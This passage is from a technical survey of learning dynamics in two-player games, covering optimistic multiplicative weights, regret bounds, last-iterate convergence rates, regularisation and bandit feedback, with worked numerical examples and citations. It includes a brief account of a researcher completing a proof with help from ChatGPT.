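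Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, predicting the opponent's next move helps because it adds a pull toward the equilibrium. Let a and b again be the log-odds of p and q. One MWU step changes (a, b) by about η(b, −a), which is at right angles to the line from the equilibrium, so it multiplies the squared distance a² + b² by 1 + η². Over the previous round, the players' payoff differences changed by about η(−a, −b), which points directly toward the equilibrium. OMWU adds η times this change to the step. This addition reduces the squared distance by a fraction of about 2η², while the MWU step increases it by η², so each round multiplies the squared distance by about 1 − η².

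In the running example, the players have no earlier payoffs in the first round, so they take a plain MWU step. This leaves p at 0.6, moves q to 0.490 and raises the KL divergence from 0.02041 to 0.02061. In the second round, heads earns the row player 0.04 less than tails, after a difference of zero in the first round. The forecast difference is therefore 0.08, and p falls to 0.598 instead of 0.599. The column player's payoffs haven't changed, so q moves to 0.480, as it does under plain MWU. The KL divergence is now 0.02042, compared with 0.02081 under plain MWU. It falls below its starting value after the third round, to 0.02021, and is roughly half its starting value after a full circuit, whereas under plain MWU it nearly doubles. After about 1,100 rounds, the duality gap of the current strategies is about 0.001.

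Predictions can also overshoot if the step size η is too large. Near this equilibrium, OMWU converges fastest at η = 0.5, where the KL divergence roughly halves every round, and it stops converging at η = 1/√3 ≈ 0.577. Hsieh, Antonakopoulos and Mertikopoulos (2021), in *Adaptive Learning in Continuous Games*, report the same threshold for the optimistic gradient method on the payoff xy. In their simulation with a step size of 0.7 and bounded strategies, even the average settles at a point that isn't an equilibrium.

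### Faster averages in zero-sum games

Alexander Rakhlin and Karthik Sridharan brought prediction of this kind to online learning in 2013. In 2015, Vasilis Syrgkanis, Alekh Agarwal, Haipeng Luo and Robert Schapire proved the regret bound on which much of the later work rests. For a player with n actions, in the form that Farina gives, it is

Reg(T) ≤ (ln n)/η + η Σ_t (largest change in any payoff)² − (1/(8η)) Σ_t (total change in own strategy)²

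The middle term raises the regret bound when the player's forecasts are bad, and the last term lowers it when the player's own strategy moves. In a two-player zero-sum game with payoffs between 0 and 1, the row player's payoffs can change only as much as the column player's strategy does. The column player's last term therefore offsets the row player's middle term, and vice versa, as long as η is at most 1/√8 ≈ 0.35. The players' regrets then add up to at most 2(ln n)/η + 2η, however long they play.

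Dividing this sum by T gives the duality gap of average play. With 10 actions each and η = 1/4, the gap after 10,000 rounds is at most 0.0019, compared with 0.021 for MWU. Guaranteeing a gap of 0.001 takes about 19,000 rounds instead of 4.6 million. *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* (2025) adds lower bounds on OMWU's regret in zero-sum games (Hedge is another name for MWU). These lower bounds are specific to OMWU, since fictitious play has bounded regret on the matrix used to prove them.

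The same bound also limits how much the strategies move. The sum of the regrets is T times a duality gap, so it can't be negative. If η is below 0.35, the negative movement terms in the bound outweigh the positive ones, and the difference is at most 2(ln n)/η + 2η. The sum of all squared movements is therefore finite, and the changes in strategy from round to round shrink to zero. This doesn't yet prove convergence, because MWU also moves very slowly near a corner, whether or not the corner is an equilibrium.

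### Regret in general games

In a general-sum game, a bound on the sum of the players' regrets isn't enough, because the largest regret is what matters and one player's very negative regret can offset another's large positive one. Syrgkanis and his co-authors bounded each player's regret by a multiple of T^(1/4), and Chen and Peng reduced the exponent to 1/6 for two players. In 2021, Constantinos Daskalakis, Maxwell Fishelson and Noah Golowich showed that OMWU's regret grows no faster than (ln T)^4, by studying both how much the payoffs change and how much those changes themselves change.

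*Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) and *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) use more elaborate forecasts to obtain regret bounds that don't depend on T. For OMWU itself, *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha, 2026) lowers the power of ln T in the bound from four to one. *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha, 2026) proves a bound for plain OMWU that doesn't depend on T either, but the proof doesn't establish how the bound depends on the size of the game.

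Dagan, Eisen and colleagues (2026) found in *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* that the answer depends on the number of players. With two players who each have n actions, a step size of order 1/n keeps each player's regret below a constant multiple of n ln n, however long they play. With three players, for every small enough fixed step size, there is a game with n actions per player in which some player's regret becomes exponentially large in n.

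A forecast helps only if payoffs change slowly. If they oscillate with a period longer than six rounds, the forecast lowers regret. If the period is shorter, the forecast is so far out of phase that regret grows in every round. With two players and small steps, each player's payoffs change only when the other player's strategy changes, and this feedback limits fast oscillations. Dagan and colleagues break the feedback by adding a third player, who watches the other two go through a four-round cycle. Small steps produce only slow oscillations, so the construction uses a chain of eight-action blocks, each oscillating twice as fast as the one before.

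*Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha and Luo, 2026) gets around this by varying the step size. Each player takes smaller steps when a smoothed version of their regret is far from zero in either direction, so even a player who is doing unusually well slows down. The table gives the bounds on each player's regret for N players with n actions each, leaving out constant factors.

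| Rule | Source | Regret per player |
|---|---|---|
| OMWU, fixed step | Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich (2021) | N ln n (ln T)^4 |
| OMWU, fixed step | Ha | √N ln n ln T |
| OMWU, fixed step, two players | Dagan and colleagues | n ln n |
| Higher-order forecasts | Liu and colleagues | N^21 (ln n)^4 |
| Higher-order forecasts | Abbadi and colleagues | N³ (ln n)² |
| OMWU, adaptive steps | Ha and Luo | √N ln n |

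The constants are large. Ha and Luo's full bound is 5120 √N ln n, which is about 16,700 for two players (N = 2) with 10 actions each (n = 10). The ordinary MWU bound is smaller than that for about the first 240 million rounds. These results mainly establish how regret grows, and actual regret is probably much lower than the bounds in most games.

### Convergence when the equilibrium is unique

Daskalakis and Panageas gave the first proof that OMWU's strategies converge, for zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium. In the first phase of their proof, the KL divergence from the equilibrium falls every round by ½η² times the variance of the forecast payoffs under the current strategies, up to an error of order η³.

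The fall in divergence outweighs the error unless the variance is very small. If some action has probability above α and a payoff more than α away from the player's average, the variance is at least α³, so the divergence keeps falling as long as α is a large enough multiple of η^(1/3). The divergence is at most ln(nm) when players with n and m actions start from uniform strategies, so this phase lasts at most about ln(nm)/η³ rounds. When it ends, every action is either rare or earns close to the player's average.

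That description also fits MWU's false rest points, such as the corners of matching pennies. Daskalakis and Panageas rule these out using the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the current strategies. Because this divergence has decreased at every step so far, an action with equilibrium probability x*_i > 0 still has probability of at least about (nm)^(−1/x*_i). If η^(1/3) is below this bound for every such action, the equilibrium's actions are all still in play, and the strategies must be near the equilibrium. In a game with 10 actions per player and a uniform equilibrium, the bound is 10^(−20), so η must be below 10^(−60).

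In the second phase, a local argument finishes the proof. Close to the equilibrium, the rule is approximately linear, and the strategies converge if every eigenvalue λ of the linear map has absolute value below one. For the actions in use, the nonzero eigenvalues satisfy

λ(λ − 1)/(2λ − 1) = iσ

where σ is a real number proportional to η. For small σ, the larger solution has |λ|² = (1 + √(1 − 4σ²))/2 ≈ 1 − σ², which is below one unless σ = 0. In matching pennies σ = η, so at η = 0.1 the KL divergence near the equilibrium halves about every 68 rounds. MWU doubles it about every 70.

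The proof uses uniqueness in three places:

- To conclude that a pair of strategies with a small duality gap is close to the equilibrium. With several equilibria, it could be close to a different one.
- To show that every action outside the equilibrium earns strictly less than the value of the game, by some margin g. This gives the action an eigenvalue of e^(−ηg), which is below one. If the action only tied, its eigenvalue would be exactly one.
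- To rule out σ = 0. An eigenvalue of one among the actions in use would mean that the players could shift their strategies slightly and still be at an equilibrium.

In the version of matching pennies with a safe column, any p between 0.4 and 0.6 is part of an equilibrium. A small change in p within this range doesn't affect either player's next move, so its eigenvalue is one. The linear map then neither shrinks nor amplifies the change, so this method of proof can't be used to determine where p ends up.

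Daskalakis and Panageas also ran OMWU on random matrices with 25 to 250 actions per player. They counted the rounds until the strategies were within 0.1 of the equilibrium, measured by adding up the differences in all probabilities. The count grew between linearly and quadratically with the number of actions. They note that large steps sometimes led to cycles.

### A rate, and what it hides

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization*, still assume a unique equilibrium but remove the restriction to tiny steps. They write OMWU so that each player updates a base strategy by plain MWU, then repeats the step from the new base to get the strategy for the next round, leaving the base unchanged. For payoffs between −1 and 1 and any step size up to 1/8, they prove that the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the base strategies,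 plus a sixteenth of the divergence between the base strategies and the strategies last played, never increases.

From this they derive a linear rate, meaning that the KL divergence shrinks by at least a fixed fraction per round over the long run. The fraction depends on the game. For a game with two actions each and an equilibrium at (p*, q*) strictly between 0 and 1, the eigenvalue equation gives a loss per round, close to the equilibrium, of about

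η² D² p*(1 − p*) q*(1 − q*), with D = A11 + A22 − A12 − A21

In matching pennies this is η². It goes to zero as either equilibrium probability approaches 0 or 1, so linear convergence can still be extremely slow.

### Convergence without uniqueness

*Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (Orabona, 2026) proves convergence without the uniqueness assumption, and for more than bilinear payoffs. The payoff can be any function of the two players' mixed strategies that is concave in the maximising player's strategy, convex in the other's, and smooth, meaning that its gradients change at most L times as fast as the strategies. OMWU then converges to an equilibrium from any interior start with any fixed step η below 1/(3L). In a zero-sum game, L is at most the largest absolute payoff, so in matching pennies the theorem covers every η below 1/3.

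The starting point is L. D. Popov's 1980 proof for OGDA, the gradient counterpart of OMWU, which has the same condition on the step. It goes roughly like this:

1. The squared distance from play to any equilibrium, plus a small correction, never rises, and each move reduces it. The sum of the squared moves is therefore finite, and the moves shrink to zero.
2. The strategies stay within a bounded set, so there is a point to which they return infinitely often, ever more closely. Mathematicians call this a cluster point.
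3. The projected gradient step is continuous and the moves shrink to zero, so the step must leave the cluster point unchanged. A rest point of projected gradient play is an equilibrium.
4. The distance to this particular equilibrium therefore settles down to a limit. Since play keeps coming arbitrarily close to it, the limit is zero.

With KL divergence in place of squared distance, every step works for OMWU except the third. That step shows only that the cluster point is a rest point of MWU, where the actions in use earn the same but an unused action may earn more. The step fails because the derivative of the entropy, ln x_i + 1, goes to minus infinity as x_i goes to zero, so the limit doesn't exist at the boundary.

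The earlier argument that MWU can converge only to equilibria doesn't close this gap, because it assumes that play stays near the false rest point. A cluster point guarantees only that play keeps returning near it, and the probability of the better unused action could shrink again between visits. Orabona's new lemma shows that if play comes near the point late enough, it stays there.

An action is bad if it has probability zero at the false rest point but would earn more there than the actions in use, and r is the total probability of the bad actions. While play is near the false rest point, each round multiplies the probability of every bad action by at least a fixed factor greater than one, so play moves by an amount at least proportional to r. Total movement is finite, so the sum of r over all rounds spent near the point is finite.

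The false rest point is also an equilibrium of the game without the bad actions. While play is near this point, the KL divergence from it to the current strategies can therefore rise in each round by at most a multiple of r plus a term that the movement bound controls. Both terms have finite sums, so after enough rounds the remaining rises together are too small to carry play away. If play comes near the point after that, it stays near it forever. But then the bad actions gain probability in every round until they are no longer rare, which contradicts play staying near a point that doesn't use them.

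Orabona had worked on the problem on and off since 2022 and always got stuck on the unused actions. ChatGPT suggested the successful approach several times but couldn't turn it into a proof. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro succeeded after Orabona gave it a document with everything known about the problem. Orabona thinks the decisive item in the document was an easy inequality that tracks the KL divergence from an arbitrary point instead of an equilibrium. The trapping argument depends on this inequality, which researchers rarely use because its last term is hard to control.

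Orabona also finds gaps in earlier proofs. Vladimir Semenov's 2017 extension of Popov's proof to mirror descent is valid only if the penalty function is differentiable everywhere, including at the boundary, and entropy is not differentiable there. A step in *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems*, a 2019 paper by Mertikopoulos, Piliouras and four others, seems to have the same problem, and repairing it would show only that the actions in use earn the same payoff. According to the abstract for a talk by Orabona, the literature "presents only wrong proofs on this problem".

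For finite zero-sum games, though, Orabona's result is less new than this suggests. Hsieh and colleagues had already stated in 2021 that OMWU converges in these games even when the equilibrium isn't unique. Farina cites that result, as do Cai and colleagues, but Orabona does not. In Hsieh's version, each player shrinks the step according to how much their payoffs have changed so far. In zero-sum games the sum of the squared changes is finite, so the step settles at a positive value. Orabona adds a proof for a fixed step and for payoffs that aren't bilinear. Neither theorem gives a convergence rate, and Cai and colleagues point out that OMWU can't have a rate that depends only on the size of the game.

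## Why can that convergence be very slow, and what speeds it up?

With small enough steps, OMWU converges in every finite zero-sum game, but no bound on its speed holds for all games of a given size. Daskalakis and Panageas left open whether the number of rounds needed grows only polynomially with the number of actions. For fixed steps, the answer is no. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for any number of rounds, there is a game with two actions per player whose duality gap exceeds a fixed constant at some later round. OMWU weights all past payoffs equally, so a player who has done well with one action for a long time takes about as long to abandon it. Several changes to the rule remove this delay, but each has a drawback.

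### A small game with a long delay

The table shows what the row player pays the column player, where δ is a small positive number.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1/2 + δ | 1/2 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 |

Let p be the probability of row 1 and q the probability of column 1. The row player's expected loss is 1/2 + δq with row 1 and 1 − q with row 2. For the column player, column 1's expected payoff minus column 2's is (1 + δ)p − 1. The only equilibrium is p* = 1/(1 + δ), q* = 1/(2(1 + δ)), which is about 0.990 and 0.495 when δ = 0.01. The delay occurs because column 1 can be worse than column 2 for the column player by as much as 1, but never better by more than δ.

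The next table gives approximate values for OMWU with δ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, starting from even mixes.

| Round | p | q | Duality gap | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 130 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.004 | 0.62 |
| 2,600 | 1 − 10^(−30) | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.62 |
| 5,100 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

At first, column 2 is much better than column 1, so q falls. That makes row 1 better for the row player, so p rises. After about 130 rounds p passes its equilibrium value, and column 1 becomes the better column.

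But its advantage is at most 0.01, so the log-odds of q rise by at most 0.001 a round, and q needs about 2,500 rounds to climb back to 0.495. Row 1 is better throughout, so the log-odds of p keep growing, to about 68. Cai and colleagues needed 1,000 digits of precision to simulate the game correctly.

Once q passes 0.495, row 2 is the better row. The row player's log-odds of 68 now shrink by less than 0.05 a round, so undoing them takes roughly another 2,500 rounds. Meanwhile p is still almost 1, column 1 is still slightly better, and q keeps rising to 0.92. The gap came within 0.005 of zero, then grew larger than it was at the start. The players then repeat this loop, each time on a smaller scale. With δ = 0.001 the first overshoot takes about ten times as long.

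The 2024 paper attributes the delay to a lack of forgetfulness, which it describes only informally. Its theorem also covers optimistic versions of follow the regularised leader with other penalties, including the squared distance. OGDA uses the squared distance too, yet its gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T in every game of a given size. Like their plain versions, OGDA and optimistic follow the regularised leader with this penalty differ only at the edge, where follow the regularised leader keeps the part of a step that goes past the edge in its running total and OGDA does not. A player using OGDA who has reached p = 1 can therefore leave as soon as row 2 becomes better. This is good evidence that the stored total causes the delay, rather than the entropy penalty itself.

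Shrinking the steps probably doesn't help. The same authors conjecture that the delay would persist because the players would take even longer to reverse. In their runs with an adaptive step size, the loops were smaller but took more rounds. The problem also occurs in larger games, since copying each action n times gives a game with 2n actions per player in which OMWU follows the same path.

### Why OMWU makes so little progress near the edge

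The last column of the table hardly changes after round 130, and Lazarsfeld and colleagues explain why. They follow the players' summed payoffs instead of their probabilities, and assign each pair of payoff totals an energy, which for each player is

ln Σ_i exp(η × total payoff of action i)

added up over the two players. In a zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, a round changes the energy by exactly as much as it changes the KL divergence from the equilibrium, provided the totals are measured so that the equilibrium strategies earn zero on average. The replicator equation keeps the energy constant, MWU raises it, and OMWU lowers it.

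Let V be the variance of the row player's payoffs under the row player's current strategy, plus the same quantity for the column player. If the step size η is below 1/(4(54s + 9)), where s is the largest singular value of the payoff matrix, the energy falls by between η²V/20 and 5η²V/4 each round. For matching pennies, this requires η below about 0.002. Daskalakis and Panageas's earlier estimate had an error term of order η³, which could exceed the decrease in energy when V was small. The new proof shows that the errors shrink along with V.

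V is small when both players put almost all their probability on one action, or when the actions they mix earn nearly the same. Between rounds 130 and 5,100 of the example, the row player's share of V is close to zero because p is close to 1, and the column player's share is at most about δ²/4. The energy loss is about 10^(−7) per round, or less than 0.001 over these rounds, out of a total of 0.62. By contrast, OMWU with the same step size removes about 1% of the KL divergence every round in matching pennies near the equilibrium.

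MWU drifts outwards because the level curves of the energy bend away from its straight steps. The optimistic correction uses the same curvature to pull play back inwards. When one action's total is far ahead of the others, the logarithm of the sum of exponentials is almost equal to that total, so the energy is nearly linear. The correction then has little curvature to use, and convergence is slow.

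### How the rate depends on the game

From now on, δ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium, which in the example is almost the same number as before. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that each round of OMWU removes at least a fraction η²σ²w²/20 of the KL divergence, where w is the smallest probability in use at the time and σ measures how strongly a change in one player's strategy shows up in the other's payoffs. Since the KL divergence never rises, w can't fall below a limit that depends on δ. For a unique interior equilibrium this gives

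KL after t rounds ≤ 2 × (KL at the start) × exp(−(η²σ²/20) e^(−2Λ/δ) t)

where Λ is the logarithm of the number of action pairs if play starts from even mixes. The earlier bound by Wei and colleagues had an additional factor in front that grows like e^(Λ/δ).

They also prove a lower bound. For any number of rounds T there is a two-by-two game, and a set of starting points of positive size, for which

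KL after t rounds ≥ (KL at the start) × exp(−40η² e^(−1/δ) t)

for every t up to T. The rate therefore has to shrink exponentially in 1/δ, and in that sense the bounds match. Their constants are far apart. At δ = 0.1 with two actions each, e^(−1/δ) is about 5 × 10^(−5) and e^(−2Λ/δ) is about 10^(−12).

Two of their simulations show the effect at a moderate δ. Both run OMWU on a two-by-two game for 1,500 rounds with η = 0.2. In the first, both players mix evenly at equilibrium, and play starts with each choosing their first action with probability 0.25. In the second, both choose their first action with probability 0.9 at equilibrium, and play starts from even mixes. The second run converges much more slowly, and its path spends many rounds near the edge. The formula for two-by-two games in the previous section predicts part of this slowdown. If the payoffs of the two games interact equally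 strongly (the same D), convergence close to the equilibrium is about 7.7 times slower in the second.

A small σ independently slows OMWU, even when the equilibrium is uniform. Multiplying all the payoffs in matching pennies by 0.01 leaves the equilibrium at 1/2, but at η = 0.1 the KL divergence near it then takes about 690,000 rounds to halve instead of about 70. A larger step size would fix this slowdown, but not one caused by a small δ.

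### The best round and the choice of distance

A uniform rate is a convergence speed that holds for every game of a given size. Instance-dependent rates, such as the ones above, have constants that depend on the game. OMWU has no uniform rate for the last iterate, but the gap in the example was tiny for thousands of rounds before it grew. The table shows what remains possible for two-by-two games with an interior equilibrium when play starts from even mixes. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between current and equilibrium probabilities, added up over the players.

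| Where one measures | Duality gap | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last round | no uniform rate | no uniform rate | no uniform rate |
| Average over all rounds | no faster than 1/ln T | no uniform rate | no uniform rate |
| Best round so far | about T^(−1/2) | no uniform rate | no uniform rate |

The entry for the average gap comes from Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence…*. They prove that, in the game above, the gap is large for a block of about 1/δ consecutive rounds, which starts after at most about (1/δ) ln(1/δ) rounds. These bad rounds therefore make up at least about 1/ln(1/δ) of all rounds up to the end of that block. The average gap over rounds differs from the gap of the average strategies, which shrinks like 1/T.

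The same paper gave the first uniform rate for the best round, of order T^(−1/6). The proof uses the facts that some early round always has a gap of order δ, as round 130 does in the example, and that the average gap over T rounds is at most of order T^(−1/4) δ^(−1/2). The first fact gives the rate when δ is below T^(−1/6), and the second gives it when δ is larger.

Lazarsfeld and colleagues improve the rate to T^(−1/2), up to a factor of √(ln T), and conjecture that it holds for larger games. They also prove a lower bound on the best round's gap from other starting points, so the even start matters. The rate is of little use for computing an equilibrium, since the average strategies already do better, but it shows that the players come close to equilibrium at some point, even if they don't stay there.

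They also prove that nothing similar holds for the other two distances. For every T there is a two-by-two game in which the total variation from equilibrium is at least 1/3, and the KL divergence at least 1/9, in each of the first T rounds. Another two-by-two game shows how the gap can stay small in the meantime. Suppose the row player receives 1 − 2δ if both players choose their first action, 2δ − 1 if both choose their second, and 1 otherwise. At equilibrium, the row and column players choose their first actions with probabilities p and q that both equal 1 − δ. With δ = 0.001 and η = 0.1, if both players start by mixing evenly, p rises above 0.999 while q falls to about 0.26, and q then needs about 5,000 rounds to return to 1/2. The gap is small because the column player could gain at most 0.002 by switching to the first action. But q is 0.999 at equilibrium, so the total variation is about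 0.5 or more throughout those rounds.

### Forgetting on purpose

If OMWU is slow because old payoffs keep their full weight, reducing that weight over time should speed it up. Entropy regularisation does this by adding τ times the entropy of a player's strategy to that player's payoff. With this term, an MWU player multiplies the old log-probabilities by 1 − ητ each round before adding the new payoffs. This is the forgetting rule from the discussion of logit dynamics. At η = τ = 0.1, the influence of a payoff halves every 69 rounds, so the row player in the delayed example could not reach log-odds of 68.

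However, the added entropy makes play converge to the wrong point. The modified game has a single, interior equilibrium, where the duality gap of the original game is of order τ. In the delayed example, setting τ = 0.1 moves the rest point from (0.990, 0.495) to about (0.90, 0.28), where the gap is 0.05. Setting τ = 0.01 reduces the gap to about 0.0014, but a payoff's influence then takes 690 rounds to halve.

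A player who knows the number of rounds T in advance can choose τ accordingly. Cai and colleagues, in their 2025 work on average and last iterates, review methods of this kind and report a gap of order (ln T)/T in the final round. They note that a guarantee for the final round alone is easy to get, because the players could run any no-regret rule for T − 1 rounds and play their averages in round T. If τ shrinks over time so that the guarantee covers every round, the best rate they report is about T^(−1/4). Faster schedules that cut τ in stages have no valid proof that covers every round. Julien Perolat and colleagues used a related kind of regularisation to train a program for the board game Stratego.

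Mutation is a close relative of entropy regularisation, with its origin in biology. Abe, Ariu and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, add the following bonus to the payoff of each action i before the MWU update:

(μ/x_i)(r_i − x_i)

Here r is a fixed reference strategy, such as an even mix, and μ is the mutation rate. In the limit of small steps, the bonus adds μ(r_i − x_i) to the replicator equation, as if a fraction of a population switched traits at random. Rare actions get a very large bonus. At μ = 0.1 and r_i = 0.5, an action with probability 0.001 gets a bonus of about 50, so no probability stays tiny for long.

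In matching pennies with an even reference strategy, the bonus multiplies the players' log-odds by 1 − ημ each round near the equilibrium, while the MWU step increases their squared distance from the equilibrium by a fraction η². Play therefore converges if μ is greater than about η/2. With η = μ = 0.1, the KL divergence halves about every 69 rounds, as it does under OMWU. The condition on μ fits the general theorem, which requires smaller steps for smaller μ and gives exponentially fast convergence to a point where the duality gap is at most 2μ. To remove the remaining error, players can periodically replace the reference strategy with their current strategy, and play then provably converges to an exact equilibrium.

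They also add mutation to handle noise. OMWU may cycle or diverge when the players observe payoffs with random errors. Mutant MWU still converges almost surely to its rest point under suitable shrinking steps, provided no probability falls below some fixed positive level. Cai and colleagues report that later work by Abe's group reached uniform rates of about T^(−1/10) and then T^(−1/7) under noise, far slower than the rates for exact payoffs.

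### Looking further ahead

OMWU takes a forecast of the same size as its update. Fasoulakis, Pantazis and colleagues (2021), in *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games*, make the forecast much larger. In their rule, FLBR-MWU, each round has two steps:

1. Each player takes a trial MWU step with a large step size ξ. As ξ grows, this trial strategy approaches a best reply to the opponent's current strategy.
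2. Each player returns to the strategy from before the trial, and takes an ordinary MWU step of size η against the opponent's trial strategy.

In the running example with η = 0.1 and ξ = 5, the column player's trial step takes q from 0.5 to 0.12. The row player responds to 0.12 and moves from p = 0.6 to 0.563, whereas under plain MWU p would not have moved. The KL divergence drops from 0.0204 to 0.0082 in one round. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, each round multiplies the KL divergence by about (1 − ηξ)² + η². This factor is 0.26 here, compared with 0.99 for OMWU. A trial step can also be too large, since the factor exceeds one and the divergence grows when ηξ is 2 or more.

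For games with a unique equilibrium, the 2021 paper proves that the method converges if η is small, ξ is large and ηξ is below one. On random games, the method was about ten times faster than OMWU for small games and sometimes hundreds of times faster for larger ones, but the paper gives no convergence rate. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2026) proves a rate for each of two phases. If ξ is large enough, the players reach a gap of ε after at most about (1/ε²) ln(1/ε) rounds, with constants that depend only on the number of actions. After that, in games with a unique equilibrium, the gap shrinks each round by a constant factor that depends on the game.

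The two phases need different trial steps, because the first requires ηξ to be above one and the second below it. The proposed rule therefore changes ξ partway. With exact best replies throughout, play on rock-paper-scissors stalled at a gap of about 0.01. Switching to ξ = 100 once the gap had stopped falling for 200 rounds made the rule faster than OGDA. The rule was also faster than OGDA on the two-by-two game that delays OMWU, so the large trial step seems to overcome the influence of old payoffs, although no theorem proves this. On random matrices with a fixed ξ, OGDA was somewhat faster.

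The rule needs a second set of payoffs every round. It can also lead to high regret if the trial steps count as rounds of play, because a player can lose heavily in them or after them. In matching pennies with very large ξ, some starting strategies close to pure give the row player a regret of at least 0.855T after 2T rounds. The rule is therefore suited to computing an equilibrium but not to playing against an opponent one doesn't trust.

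### Playing the average

Cai and colleagues get the fastest uniform rate by having the players play their average strategies, since average play under OMWU already approaches equilibrium at the rate 1/T. Each player runs OMWU privately to produce strategies x_1, x_2 and so on, and in round t plays the mean of the first t.

The difficulty is that the private rule needs the payoffs against the opponent's private strategy, which the opponent never plays. Linearity supplies them. If ȳ_t is the mean of the column player's private strategies y_1 to y_t, then Aȳ_t is the mean of Ay_1 to Ay_t, and so

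Ay_t = t × Aȳ_t − (Ay_1 + … + Ay_{t−1})

The row player observes Aȳ_t and has already worked out the other terms. In the running example, the column player's first two private strategies are q = 0.50 and q = 0.49, so it plays their average, 0.495, in round 2. Heads then earns the row player −0.01. Doubling that and subtracting the 0 from round 1 gives −0.02, which is what heads earns against 0.49.

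The private strategies are therefore exactly those that OMWU would have produced, and the strategies in play are their averages. With two players who have n and m actions and η = 1/2, the duality gap in round T is at most 2(ln n + ln m)/T. For ten actions each, this is about 0.0009 after 10,000 rounds. The bound holds for every T without tuning, and it improves on the bounds for OGDA-type methods with a 1/T rate, which grow polynomially with the number of actions.

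This result also shows that fast convergence does not always need forgetting. The players here keep every past payoff and play the average of all their past strategies, and they still converge quickly. The 2024 paper shows that convergence can be slow when players keep every past payoff and play the regularised leader itself.

The reduction depends on both players using it. If the opponent plays something other than a running average, the recovered payoffs are wrong and the low-regret guarantee no longer holds. The proposed safeguard is for each player to monitor their regret and switch to a standard rule once it exceeds a multiple of ln T, which cannot happen if everyone follows the method. The reduction also needs payoffs that are linear in the opponent's strategy and observations that are nearly exact, since the formula multiplies any error in round t by t.

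### When players see only their own payoffs

All of this assumes that each player learns what every action would have earned. In the bandit setting, where players see only the payoffs they receive, average play can still approach equilibrium at a rate of about T^(−1/2). But Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) show in *The Harder Path* that the best possible rate for the last iterate is about T^(−1/4) if the players are uncoupled, meaning that they don't communicate or see each other's actions.

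Their proof uses games in which the row player loses one point with these probabilities, and the column player wins it.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Row 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The column player's only optimal strategy is an even mix, whatever ε is. The row player's optimal probability of row 1 is 1/(2 − 6ε), which is 0.59 for ε = 0.05 and 0.43 for ε = −0.05. The row player must therefore learn the sign of ε to avoid a gap of order |ε| in one of the two games.

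But against an even mix, both rows lose half the time in either game, so the row player learns nothing about which game is being played. If the column player chooses column 1 with probability 1/2 + d, the chance of losing with row 1 differs between the two games by 4dε, and telling them apart takes about 1/(dε)² rounds. With d = 1/2, the row player can do this in T rounds for ε of order T^(−1/2). But if the players' strategies must have a gap of order ε or less, d must also be of order ε or less. The row player then needs at least about 1/ε⁴ rounds, so the smallest ε detectable in T rounds is of order T^(−1/4).

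The limit on the convergence rate is T^(−1/4) for the root-mean-square gap and T^(−1/3) for the mean gap, because the mean gives less weight to rare rounds with a large d. If the players could see each other's actions, they could estimate every entry of the payoff matrix and reach about T^(−1/2).

Researchers took some time to find rules that attain the limit. Earlier rules converged at a rate of about T^(−1/8) with high probability. Cai and colleagues adapted the averaging method by holding each strategy fixed for a batch of rounds to estimate the payoffs accurately. Batch t lasts about t⁴ rounds, so the first t batches take about t⁵ rounds. The gap in batch t is of order 1/t, so the rate is T^(−1/5).

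Fiegel and colleagues gave two methods that reach T^(−1/4). In the first, the players mostly use their best current estimate and occasionally explore, but they need a shared random number to explore in the same rounds. The second is MWU with entropy regularisation. After T rounds, the distance to the regularised solution is of order 1/(τ√T) and the error from regularising is of order τ, so the best choice is τ = T^(−1/4), which again requires knowing T. When each player has two actions, their guarantee after a million rounds is a root-mean-square gap of at most 0.22, while their lower bound is only about 0.0001. They could not prove that the method works if τ shrinks over time. When an equilibrium strategy leaves some action unused, the regularised solution can approach the equilibrium too slowly.

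*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) removes both catches by replacing the entropy with the log barrier, −Σ ln x_i, which handles rare actions better. To estimate payoffs without bias, a player divides the observed payoff by the probability of the action taken, so a rare action occasionally produces an enormous estimate. Both penalties reduce the effect of such an estimate when the probability is small, but the log barrier reduces it more. The relevant squared size is x_i(1/x_i)² = 1/x_i under the entropy, which is bounded only on average, and x_i²(1/x_i)² = 1 under the log barrier, which is bounded in every round.

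If the step size shrinks like t^(−3/4) and the regularisation like t^(−1/4), up to a logarithm, the duality gap is of order t^(−1/4) ln t in every round t with high probability. The players don't need to share a random number or know the number of rounds T in advance. The proof doesn't work out the constants, which are expected to be large in theory but reasonable in practice.

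## How do fictitious play and regret matching behave?

Fictitious play and regret matching, the two rules without a step size, bring average play to equilibrium in zero-sum games. Fictitious play can be extremely slow, and results from 2025 and 2026 refute a 1959 conjecture about its speed. Regret matching has a guaranteed rate of T^(−1/2), and the strongest poker programs use it. The players' current strategies need not converge under either rule, though they do under some newer versions of regret matching.

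### Fictitious play in matching pennies

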